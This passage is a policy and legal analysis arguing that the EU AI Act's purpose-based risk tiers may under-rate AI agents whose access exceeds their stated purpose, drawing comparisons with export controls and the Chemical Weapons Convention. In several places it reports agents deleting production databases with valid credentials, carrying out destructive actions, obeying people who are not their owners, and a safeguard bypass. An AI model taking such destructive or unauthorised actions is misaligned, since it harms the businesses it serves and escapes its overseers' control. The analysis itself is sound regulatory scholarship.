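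Nobody can tell from these data whether the second condition holds. The researchers could see the tools an agent used and the surrounding text, but they had limited visibility into the systems their customers had built. They might have missed a restriction on the customer's server, making an agent look more dangerous than it is, or a forgotten token on a developer's laptop, making it look safer.

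In the sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have a safeguard, but the share of agents with one could be very different, because some agents make far more calls than others. For example, a company might have ten agents, of which one makes 900 calls a month without a safeguard and the other nine make a total of 100 calls with safeguards. Then 90% of the calls would lack a safeguard, but only 10% of the agents would. Anthropic acknowledges that its method gives extra weight to agents that work in many small steps, as coding agents do. Its data also cover only one model provider.

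The AI Agent Index avoids that problem by looking at products, but its 30 agents can't be used to estimate the missing rate because Staufer and colleagues included only agents that could change things in their surroundings. A product's features also don't show which credentials a customer will add. Even with a random sample of 30, if half the agents were mismatched, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

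Lists of incidents are even less suitable for estimating a rate. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells a security product for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the individual cases may still be sound. The larger problem is that the total number of comparable agents in use is missing. If there were 10,000, 188 failures would mean that nearly 2% had caused recorded damage, but if there were a million, the figure would be about 0.02%.

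Selective reporting can also make AI agent incidents look more or less common than they are. A deletion by an AI agent makes the news more easily than the same mistake by an engineer, but many companies would rather not publicise either. Incident lists also leave out agents that have far too much access if nothing goes wrong, although this is the kind of mismatch critics have in mind.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some agents with ordinary office or programming jobs have had access that could seriously harm a business, and that in several cases the company responsible for that access did not realise how far it extended. It cannot establish what percentage of agents have such access or that these agents are typical.

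A better estimate would require a random sample of installed agents, with each one's stated purpose, likely tier and full reach. About 385 installations would be enough to estimate the share of mismatched agents to within five percentage points at a 95% confidence level. Measuring reach would be harder than drawing the sample. For each installation, someone would have to trace the indirect routes as well as the official permissions, much as Dunagan and colleagues did for one corporate network, and each company would have to allow it.

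## End use and capability in export control and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nobody knows what share of AI agents have more access than their purpose requires. Similarly, export licensing officials rarely know how many buyers misdescribe their plans, but export control laws do not depend on that number. These laws use two tests. Lists identify items by their technical features, whatever the buyer says they are for. Catch-all controls require a licence for an unlisted item when its end use (what the recipient will do with it) or its end user is of concern.

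### Lists and catch-all controls

Both tests apply to dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with civil and military uses. In the EU, the tests come from Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. Its rules on scope are in Articles 3 to 11, which Respectus' *EU* (2024) reproduces online. Article 3 requires an exporter to get an authorisation for any item in Annex I, which runs to several hundred pages and describes machines, chemicals, electronics and software by properties such as size, speed and composition.

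Article 4 is a catch-all for unlisted items. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's own summary, such an item needs an authorisation if it is intended, even in part, for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a component of military items that left the EU without permission. This applies only if the national authority informs the exporter that the item may be meant for such a use, or if the exporter already knows this. An exporter that already knows must tell the authority and wait for a decision.

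Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning products specially designed to watch people covertly through information systems. Exporters need a licence if the authority tells them that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The European Commission originally proposed a list of such products, but the law firm Steptoe's note *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter Into Force* explains that the final text relies on the catch-all instead.

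The US Export Administration Regulations have the same structure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters to check whether an item is on the Commerce Control List and to work through ten general prohibitions. The fifth bars exports to prohibited end uses or end users, and the tenth bars anyone from going ahead with a deal they know involves a violation. The detailed end-use rules are in Part 744, which BIS reproduces in *Part 744 Control Policy End-User and End-Use Based*. Part 744 also contains lists of organisations, such as the Entity List, and exporters may need a licence to ship even ordinary goods to the organisations on them.

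A rule that depends on what exporters know could reward them for not asking. BIS therefore defines "knowledge" to include both positive knowledge and awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer this awareness when a company disregards the facts or deliberately avoids them. BIS also publishes warning signs, known as red flags, such as an order that does not fit the customer's line of business. An example is a small bakery ordering advanced computers.

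BIS can itself decide that a particular export needs a licence and tell the company so in an "is informed" notice. The notice takes effect at once. If the goods are already on their way, the company must not continue the shipment until it has the licence.

### Two chemical reactors

Suppose a pesticide maker in Peru orders two 1,000-litre reaction vessels from a German manufacturer, one lined with glass and the other made of ordinary stainless steel.

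The glass-lined vessel falls under entry 2B350 of Annex I, which covers reaction vessels of more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of glass or another listed corrosion-resistant material. Chemists use such vessels to make pesticides and medicines, but could also use them to make nerve agents. Because the vessel is listed, the manufacturer needs an authorisation to export it, however plausible the order is. The manufacturer applies to the national licensing office with an end-use statement from the buyer. Officials consider the intended use and the risk that the vessel will end up elsewhere, and will probably approve the sale.

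If the buyer were in Japan, the manufacturer could rely on a Union general export authorisation. The regulation, as reproduced by EU Monitor, makes this kind of authorisation available to all exporters who respect its conditions. An American manufacturer would find the vessel under the same number on the Commerce Control List and then look up the destination in a chart of countries.

The steel vessel is not listed, because ordinary stainless steel contains too little nickel and chromium to meet the entry. No official will see the sale unless a catch-all applies. If the buyer turns down installation and training and asks for delivery to a military research site, the manufacturer may still know nothing for certain. Under the American definition of knowledge, deliberately failing to ask would count, and the company would need a licence if the vessel was going to be used for chemical weapons.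 Under Article 4, the German manufacturer must report what it is aware of, and member states can extend the duty to cases where it has grounds for suspicion.

The glass-lined vessel's lining and volume determine whether an official examines the sale, and the buyer's purpose then helps the official decide whether to allow it. No official gets involved in the sale of the steel vessel unless somebody first suspects the buyer's purpose.

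### When a list covers too much

Technical lists work badly when harmless and harmful items have the same features. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common control lists, added an entry on "intrusion software" because member governments were worried about companies selling spyware to repressive regimes. They defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections in order to extract or change data, or to run instructions from outside. The entry controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

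Security researchers do much the same work to get flaws fixed. To prove a flaw exists, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the details to the software's maker, who may be in another country. On a literal reading of the entry, that message could be an unlicensed export of technology for developing intrusion software. In 2015 BIS proposed bringing the entry into US law and requiring licences for every destination except Canada. It did not go ahead with the proposal because researchers and companies objected strongly. The same year, HP cited legal complications when it pulled out of a Tokyo hacking contest where entrants reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

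In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology from export controls when people exchange it to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The negotiators had to bring purpose back into a technical list because a spyware company's code and a researcher's code can do the same things.

### When a list covers too little

Manufacturers can also design products to fall just below a numerical threshold. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of data transfer to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 16 × 312 = 4,992, and its transfer rate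 is 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second.

| Nvidia chip | Transfer rate to other chips (GB/s) | Processing score | Above the 2022 thresholds? | Above the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | No | No |

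In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on transfer rates and added one based on processing score per unit of chip area. IET's *US to enforce new restrictions on China chips*, a news item from a British engineering institution, describes the new rules as a response to loopholes in the 2022 rules. The new rules also restricted sales to 21 countries, including Iran and Russia, partly because officials feared that buyers there would pass the equipment on to China. Rhodium Group's *All In*, a research firm's analysis, describes the new rules as an attempt to get ahead of future technical advances.

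Nvidia nevertheless produced the H20, whose score fell below the new thresholds. In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, although it began allowing sales again that summer. Officials can issue this kind of notice without setting a new threshold, so they can quickly restrict a product that the list doesn't cover and lift the restriction just as quickly.

### Promises after delivery

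End-use controls have a different weakness because they rely mostly on evidence from the buyer. A buyer can sign a truthful end-use statement and later change its plans or resell the item. Officials can visit the site, but they usually need the buyer and its government to cooperate, and they see only what is there that day.

Governments sometimes treat uncertainty itself as a reason for stricter control. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign parties whose trustworthiness it could not confirm. China's commerce ministry has a comparable list, to which it added 20 Japanese organisations, including Subaru and TDK, on 24 February 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities* (2026) reports that the ministry listed them because it could not verify the end users and end uses of dual-use items, a ground that does not require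 proof that they had misused anything. Chinese exporters can no longer use general licences when they sell to any of the 20.

### AI models as exports

Governments have applied both tests to AI itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which created an export control entry for model weights, the trained numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of a model. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. This capability test used training compute as a stand-in and was combined with rules about destinations.

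In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to start planning because it expected enough of the rule to survive the change of government. That forecast proved wrong when the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

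The department returned to export control a year later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes a letter that reached Anthropic on 12 June 2026 and ordered the company to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

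The government did not publish the order or its legal basis, so lawyers had to infer which test it had applied. The order was most likely an "is informed" notice. Just Security notes that Commerce has often used such notices for sales to specific buyers who may be connected with weapons of mass destruction. This order covered every foreigner, so it did not separate dangerous users from harmless ones.

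The government was apparently concerned about capability. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other public models shared it. If Sacks's account is right, officials used a catch-all procedure to create, in effect, a two-item list.

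It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a customer abroad types a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein notes that export control has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access. A Harvard Law Review post adds that BIS itself had said potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfer to cover mere use.

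The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the department's letter exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. This was an ordinary end-user test. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, after what Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls recurring flip-flopping. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the episode turned a supposedly voluntary scheme for powerful models into de facto licensing.

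China's approach is more systematic. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalogue of controlled exports (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban the export of any agent that is specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work and also performs at a high level, according to the Chinese financial news report *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (华尔街见闻, 2026). An agent must meet both conditions, so this entry combines purpose with capability. Global Times' shorter English report, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), mentions only the purposes.

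Other agents would need a licence because of their capability alone. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, gives a set of thresholds, any one of which is enough:

- **Planning:** the agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing the task and at least 90% success on the steps.
- **Teamwork:** at least 60 agents can work together at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time.
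- **Tools:** the agent supports at least 200 third-party tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

The threshold for tools depends on how many tools an agent can handle and how well, but not on what those tools give access to. An agent that chooses skilfully among 200 calculators and weather services could need a licence, while version B of the ticket agent, with a few tools and an administrator credential, might not.

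The draft uses the same threshold for models as the withdrawn American rule, 10^26 operations. It also covers models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable. Technology that is already public is exempt. 荣 therefore expects the controls to cover the closed model ERNIE 5.0 because of its size, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but whose maker has published the weights.

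The central question for China's Ministry of Commerce is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as such a transfer, though licensing would be easier if the servers belong to the exporter. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that providing access through apps, websites and programming interfaces would not count. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies with the ministry and state the recipient and the intended use, so officials will collect information about purpose even where the controls depend on capability.

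| Measure | What brings an AI model or agent under control | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule, January 2025 | Unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations | Capability | Withdrawn from May 2025 |
| US order, June 2026 | Being one of two named models, with a foreign user | Catch-all procedure, apparently for reasons of capability | Lifted within three weeks |
| China's draft, banned agents | A sensitive purpose and high performance | Both | Draft |
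| China's draft, restricted agents | Meeting a threshold for planning, teamwork or tools | Capability | Draft |

None of these measures would respond to a customer giving an agent an administrator password.

### Types and quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. Its negotiators had to deal with substances that no government could ban outright. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water, but the German army also used it as a weapon at Ypres in 1915. Article II therefore treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless somebody intends it for a permitted purpose. This exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection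 against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

A permitted purpose is therefore not enough if the chemical is of the wrong kind or there is too much of it. This part of the rule can be called the proportion test, since it checks whether the kind and amount of chemical someone holds fit their stated purpose. It lets an inspector check that purpose against the contents of a warehouse.

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in some inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. A small ink company that keeps two tonnes and can show the ink it made from earlier deliveries would not need to explain its stock. If it held 300 tonnes, inspectors would want to know why, even if its customers, products and paperwork were the same.

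The best-known use of this reasoning concerns biological weapons, which a separate treaty bans with similar wording about types and quantities. In 1988 Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, and later told United Nations inspectors they were for hospital tests. By 1995 the inspectors had found that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted almost two centuries. The packages were also far larger than hospital laboratories normally buy. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

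Inspectors cannot examine every tank of every chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also contains three lists, called schedules, that rank chemicals roughly by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | One of the limits or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | A state may hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
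| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Limited | States declare plants that make, process or consume more than 1 tonne a year |
| 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Large-scale | States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

Thresholds are lower for the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2. For BZ, which incapacitates people, the figure is 1 kilogram.

The schedules determine what states declare and where inspectors routinely go, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. In 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. No schedule included Novichoks at the time, but the substance was still a chemical weapon because the attackers had no permitted purpose for it. Member states added Novichoks to Schedule 1, effective June 2020.

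The proportion test is harder to apply than a list. Officials need to know how much of a chemical a normal business uses, and a careful offender can keep its stocks within plausible limits. For the most poisonous substances, the amount needed for an attack may be too small to stand out. Enforcement also covers much less than the definition does. Routine inspections concentrate on declared plants. Members can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" to check a suspected violation, but none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

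### Annex III compared

Annex III of the AI Act resembles a catch-all export control because both depend on use. But a catch-all is a second check, applied only to products that the control list doesn't cover, while an AI system that falls outside both Annex III and the product route faces no further check.

| Regime | What brings something under control | What happens to a dangerous case that nobody listed |
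|---|---|---|
| Export control | Listed technical features | A catch-all may require a licence because of the end use or end user |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxicity, unless the purpose, type and quantity are all acceptable | The definition covers it anyway |
| Annex III | A listed intended purpose | It stays outside the high-risk class unless the product route applies |

The order of the questions also differs. An official who licenses the glass-lined reactor starts from its features and then asks what the buyer wants it for, whereas a provider applying Annex III starts from the purpose and can stop there if it is not listed. Version B's administrator credential therefore goes unexamined. Under a proportion test, handling tickets may justify permission to restart servers but hardly justifies permission to delete them.

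The Act provides a partial safeguard in Article 79, which lets national authorities investigate any AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But they evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, which imposes few requirements on systems outside the high-risk class. Authorities would also usually need some sign of trouble before starting an investigation.

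A closed list is easier for exporters to apply. The German manufacturer can look up the glass-lined reactor in a few minutes. For the steel one, it has to train sales staff to spot odd requests, keep records of what they noticed, and accept that a prosecutor may later disagree with their judgement. This is especially hard for small companies. The EU's lawmakers avoided imposing that uncertainty on every firm that sells office software.

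### An export is a single event

Export control depends on a moment when an official can stop a shipment. The glass-lined reactor leaves the factory on a particular day, its volume and lining do not change in transit, and the licence names the buyer. An agent's access has no equivalent moment, because an administrator can add a credential the day after a licence is granted and make that licence out of date. If every change needed a new licence, companies would probably stop making useful changes or stop reporting them.

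The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison because it covers possession as well as transfer. A chemical plant's stocks can rise and fall every day without anyone's permission. States declare the past year's activities and the next year's plans for plants above the thresholds, while the general purpose criterion applies at all times. A similar continuing duty could in principle cover an agent whose credentials keep changing. Annual declarations would be too infrequent, since a deployer might grant and remove dangerous access many times between them.

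Chemicals are easier to measure than an agent's access, because an inspector can weigh a stock of thiodiglycol but can't judge how dangerous an agent's credentials are by counting them. The single token used to delete PocketOS's database was more dangerous than any number of keys that only allow someone to read a calendar. An inspector would have to trace what each credential gives access to, directly and indirectly.

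Export officials worry about buyers who lie about their purpose, while a company that uses a support agent is usually honest about the agent's purpose. An end-use control depends on finding harmful intent, and there was none at Replit or PocketOS, so a catch-all copied directly from export law would have missed both cases.

The severity of the possible harm also matters. The Convention can presume that a toxic chemical is a weapon until its holder gives an acceptable explanation, because the alternative may be mass killing. Few people would accept the same presumption about every password in an office. Export control also offers little guidance on online services, which is how many AI agents reach their users. China's draft expressly excludes most of these services, and American law may do so too.

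### What carries over to agents

The histories of these regimes support testing both purpose and capability. The Wassenaar countries began with a technical description and had to add purposes. American officials set numerical limits for chips and then needed notices for products that fell below them. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, but its inspectors could hardly work without the schedules and their thresholds. The AI Act also uses both tests, but it applies the purpose test to systems and the capability test to models, so neither test compares a particular agent's purpose with what that agent can do.

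This evidence concerns how rules fail and does not show that the regimes prevent much harm. Nobody can measure how many weapons the regimes prevented, and Nvidia's Chinese customers bought powerful chips under every version of the thresholds. A rule may have lasted for decades in export law and still not work for AI agents.

The proportion test seems to apply to AI agents better than licensing does. It compares holdings with a stated purpose and can be used at any time, so it doesn't depend on a single moment of transfer or a dishonest owner. It can also use the description of purpose that the AI Act already requires from providers of high-risk systems. It still lacks an agreed way to measure reach and an estimate of how much access a given job normally needs, comparable to the inspectors' figure for Iraqi hospitals.

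The chip episode shows why it matters how a rule measures an agent's reach. If a rule counted credentials or tools, companies could lower the count by replacing ten narrow credentials with one broad one, which would make the agent more dangerous. The rule's threshold would have to be based on the damage an agent could do, and officials would need to be able to revise it quickly.

The American definition of knowledge may be useful too, although it would have to cover what a credential makes possible instead of what a buyer intends. An exporter who deliberately avoids asking where a reactor is going is still responsible. A company that gives an agent an administrator's token without finding out what the token gives access to has avoided a similar question.

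## The argument that purpose-based tiers under-rate agents, premise by premise

Export officials and chemical weapons inspectors check what an item can do as well as what it is for, while a provider applying Annex III of the AI Act mostly checks only the purpose. Critics conclude that the Act rates many agents too low. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harm an agent can do depends heavily on its reach.
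2. Classification by purpose does not take reach into account.
3. An agent's reach often exceeds what its purpose suggests, and the resulting errors mostly put agents in too low a tier.
4. No other rule fills the gap.

The conclusion is that purpose-based tiers systematically under-rate agents. The first three premises would be enough to show that the tiers are inaccurate. The fourth matters because an inaccurate tier does little damage if another law already makes companies control what their agents can reach.

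### What scholars and the Commission say

Gardhouse and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They write that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which may have little to do with its predefined purpose. When an agent gains new access, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations". But most of their article covers agents that are already high-risk, and they find the rules for those agents weak too. Deployers choose an agent's tools and permissions, yet the Act gives them few duties. The provider of a high-risk system must design ways for people to oversee it, but as Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, it does not clearly require the deployer to implement those measures. Moving version B of the ticket agent into the high-risk class might therefore help less than critics hope.

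In a shorter article, *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, two of the three authors, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), say that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. As remedies, they want technical standards that deal with agents explicitly, and guidance from the AI Office for the makers of the most powerful models. They do not ask for new tiers. Better standards for high-risk systems would not bind version B's provider, whose agent is outside that class.

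Osmond and Jego (2026) judge the Act more harshly in *Mind the Gap*, calling its reliance on a static intended purpose its "foundational flaw". They compared eleven legal and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six companies that develop agents. They argue that the rules are too broad, because they cover AI systems that pose no special risk as agents, and also too narrow, because they miss engineering decisions, such as permissions, that determine how much damage an agent can do. Their evidence consists of definitions, so it cannot show how often agents end up in the wrong tier.

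Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, are more confident in existing law. They point out that because the Act regulates uses, an agent that screens CVs faces the full requirements, while one built on the same technology to summarise meetings has only transparency duties. They advise every provider to begin with a full inventory of the external actions the agent can take, including which data and systems it uses and whose rights it could affect. To determine which laws apply, the provider asks whether each tool processes personal data, connects to a smart device, publishes on an online platform or operates in a regulated sector.

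A provider that did this for version B would have to record that the agent can delete servers. The inventory comes close to describing the agent's reach, but it is used to identify which laws apply and does not change the tier. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

The European Commission considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient. It accepts that an agent must be able to carry out actions that may affect its environment, but does not make those actions a separate ground for high-risk status. *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes agents as subject to several overlapping laws, with the AI Act at the centre. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg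 argue that interactions between agents create new risks in the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents across different systems, and that oversight should therefore move there.

These writers mostly agree that an agent's access matters, but they disagree about whether the AI Act's tiers should address it.

### Reach, competence and safeguards

The obvious objection to the first premise is that harm also depends on an agent's competence and safeguards. In the earlier invented calculation, two independent reviewers cut version B's expected loss from €200,000 a month to €20, so someone who knew only the agent's credentials could badly misjudge the danger.

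This shows that reach alone does not determine harm, though harm may still depend heavily on it. Osmond and Jego compare a huge, advanced model that only writes text with a smaller, older one that runs in a loop and can write to a database. They regard only the second as an agent, because the first cannot act.

Many of the best safeguards also work by limiting reach. Nannini and colleagues argue that if a model shouldn't delete files, the software connecting it to them should offer no delete command. Telling the model not to delete files is not a security control, they say, because the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them but not to send or delete them.

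They cite two studies in support. Kim and colleagues surveyed attacks on agents and found that existing defences do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. Shapira and colleagues tested agents that could use email and run commands on a computer, and found that they carried out destructive actions and obeyed people who were not their owners. The test shows that such failures happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary offices.

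A company can also check some limits on an agent's reach more easily than the agent's competence. An administrator can confirm in a few minutes that a credential does not permit deletion, although finding every indirect route to deletion takes much longer.

The premise is weaker for harm from judging people, since a CV screener can do damage with access only to the CV. But the harm an agent can do by changing or disclosing things depends heavily on its reach, so the premise holds in that narrower form.

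### What the classification takes into account

Defenders of the Act can answer the second premise by arguing that providers are not free to hide what their agents do. The intended purpose has to cover an agent's functions and conditions of use, and the draft guidelines consider capabilities and linked actions in some cases. Before the Commission adds a use to Annex III, Article 7 also requires it to consider how autonomously such systems act and how easily people can reverse the results.

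But a provider uses the information about functions and linked actions only to decide whether an agent has a listed use. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox notes that linked actions matter where they serve a high-risk purpose. The factors in Article 7 apply to whole categories of use. They could help the Commission decide whether to list server maintenance, but a provider does not apply them to its own agent.

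The classification also does not depend on human involvement. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that such involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use. Version B therefore stays outside the class even if the company dismisses the engineer who approved its restarts.

Sources differ on how version B's sector affects its tier. Nannini and colleagues list agents for IT operations, which restart services and manage tickets, as high-risk when they work in critical infrastructure. They published in April 2026, six weeks before the Commission's draft excluded ticket management. If the final guidelines took their broader view, version B might become high-risk, but version A probably would too, because the sector would determine the tier.

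Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's description of an agent and consider how customers actually use it. The answer could matter a great deal for a general assistant that a customer uses for recruitment, but it matters much less for version B, because handling tickets is both its stated purpose and its actual use.

Osmond and Jego go further and argue that a fixed purpose cannot work for agents at all, because an agent invents its own steps and the developer cannot foresee them. This seems too strong. A provider may be unable to predict which command an agent will choose, but it can find out which commands a credential allows. Osmond and Jego make much the same point when they criticise the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. If an agent reads more personal data than it needs, they write, that is because the developer failed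 to restrict its access.

The second premise therefore holds for Annex III, the route by which most agents would be classified as high-risk. It is less accurate for AI in regulated products, because the failure test for safety components includes what a malfunction could do to people and property.

### Which way the errors run

The third premise contains two claims, and the first is unproven. Some agents with modest purposes have had dangerous access, but the incident reports and usage data cannot show how common such agents are. The second claim, about the direction of the errors, is easier to examine because an agent's purpose and reach can combine in only four ways.

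| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose listed in Annex III** | A CV screener with no tools: *high-risk* | A recruitment agent that can also change every employee's pay: *high-risk* |
| **Purpose not listed** | A ticket agent that can only apply labels: *not high-risk* | Version B, which can delete customers' servers: *not high-risk* |

Version B is the critics' main example. The CV screener is in the stricter class because lawmakers put recruitment on the list, and they did so because such tools can keep people from getting jobs. Its tier is not too high just because its reach is narrow and it cannot change a single file.

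A little algebra shows why the errors might favour one direction. Let U be the risk from how people use a system's output, and R the risk from what the system can reach. Suppose that either risk is enough to justify strict rules. The right tier then depends on whichever is larger:

**Overall risk = max(U, R)**

A purpose-based tier measures only U. Overall risk is the larger of U and R, so a tier that measures U correctly can be too low but never too high. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, the CV screener might have U = 8 and R = 1. Its overall risk is 8, and the tier also rates it at 8. Version B might have U = 1 and R = 9, so the tier would rate it at 1 instead of 9.

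The result depends on U being measured correctly, which is doubtful for general assistants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and says providers may find this presumption hard to rebut. An office assistant whose advertising mentions recruitment may therefore count as high-risk even for a customer who uses it only to draft emails.

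Purpose-based tiers could over-rate more agents than they under-rate. Suppose a country has 1,000 agents, none of which are used for a listed purpose. Of these, 300 are general assistants, 50 of which have dangerous access. The other 700 have specialised, unlisted purposes, and 100 of them have dangerous access. If all the general assistants count as high-risk, the tiers over-rate the 250 that lack dangerous access and under-rate the 100 specialised agents that have it.

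Providers can change this result by rewriting their documents. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises them to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they want to sell a high-risk system. Suppose the providers of 80% of the assistants follow this advice, and dangerous access is equally common among the assistants that leave the high-risk class and those that stay.

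| Treatment of the 300 general assistants | Agents over-rated | Agents under-rated |
|---|---|---|
| All count as high-risk | 250 | 100 |
| 80% leave the high-risk class | 50 | 140 |

The agents are equally dangerous in both cases, but most of the errors now put agents in too low a tier. The 40 newly under-rated agents were previously in the high-risk class only because of their advertising.

Counting agents also gives every error the same weight. Over-rating an email assistant makes its provider pay for unnecessary paperwork and testing, while under-rating version B could contribute to the loss of a customer's business. A regulator would need to estimate the harm from each kind of error to say which does more in total.

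Many systems are hard to classify even by purpose. For instance, an agent that analyses leases might count as evaluating evidence for a court once its owner uses it in a lawsuit. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40% had no conclusive classification. The study dates from March 2023, before the final Act and the draft guidelines, so the share may be smaller now. Providers classify their own systems and save money if they stay below the threshold, so they will probably place many unclear cases below it, despite the risk of fines.

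### Other EU laws on access

An agent below the high-risk threshold may still be subject to other EU laws. Five of them matter most for the fourth premise.

| Law | What it requires concerning access | What it mainly leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must protect their products against unauthorised access | Agents sold purely as online services, and harm done with valid access |
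| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in listed sectors must control access to their systems | Most small organisations and all unlisted sectors |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations must protect personal data in proportion to the risk | Information that is not about identifiable people |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must limit access to what approved work requires | Organisations outside finance, except some of their suppliers |
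| Product Liability Directive | No direct access rule, but makers must compensate people for damage from defective products | Losses suffered by businesses |

**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers software sold on its own as well as connected devices. Nannini and colleagues consider it the EU product law that most naturally covers agents. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The remaining requirements, including secure default settings, apply from 11 December 2027. The Act would normally cover a coding agent that programmers install on their computers, but it may not cover an agent that customers use only through a website.

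The law also covers only cybersecurity. It addresses whether an outsider could get in or interfere, whereas the agent at PocketOS deleted a database using a valid token. Nannini and colleagues argue that if an agent is neither high-risk nor built into a physical product, no law requires its maker to ensure in advance that its normal operation will not harm people. They call this "a gap that no ex-ante regime currently fills".

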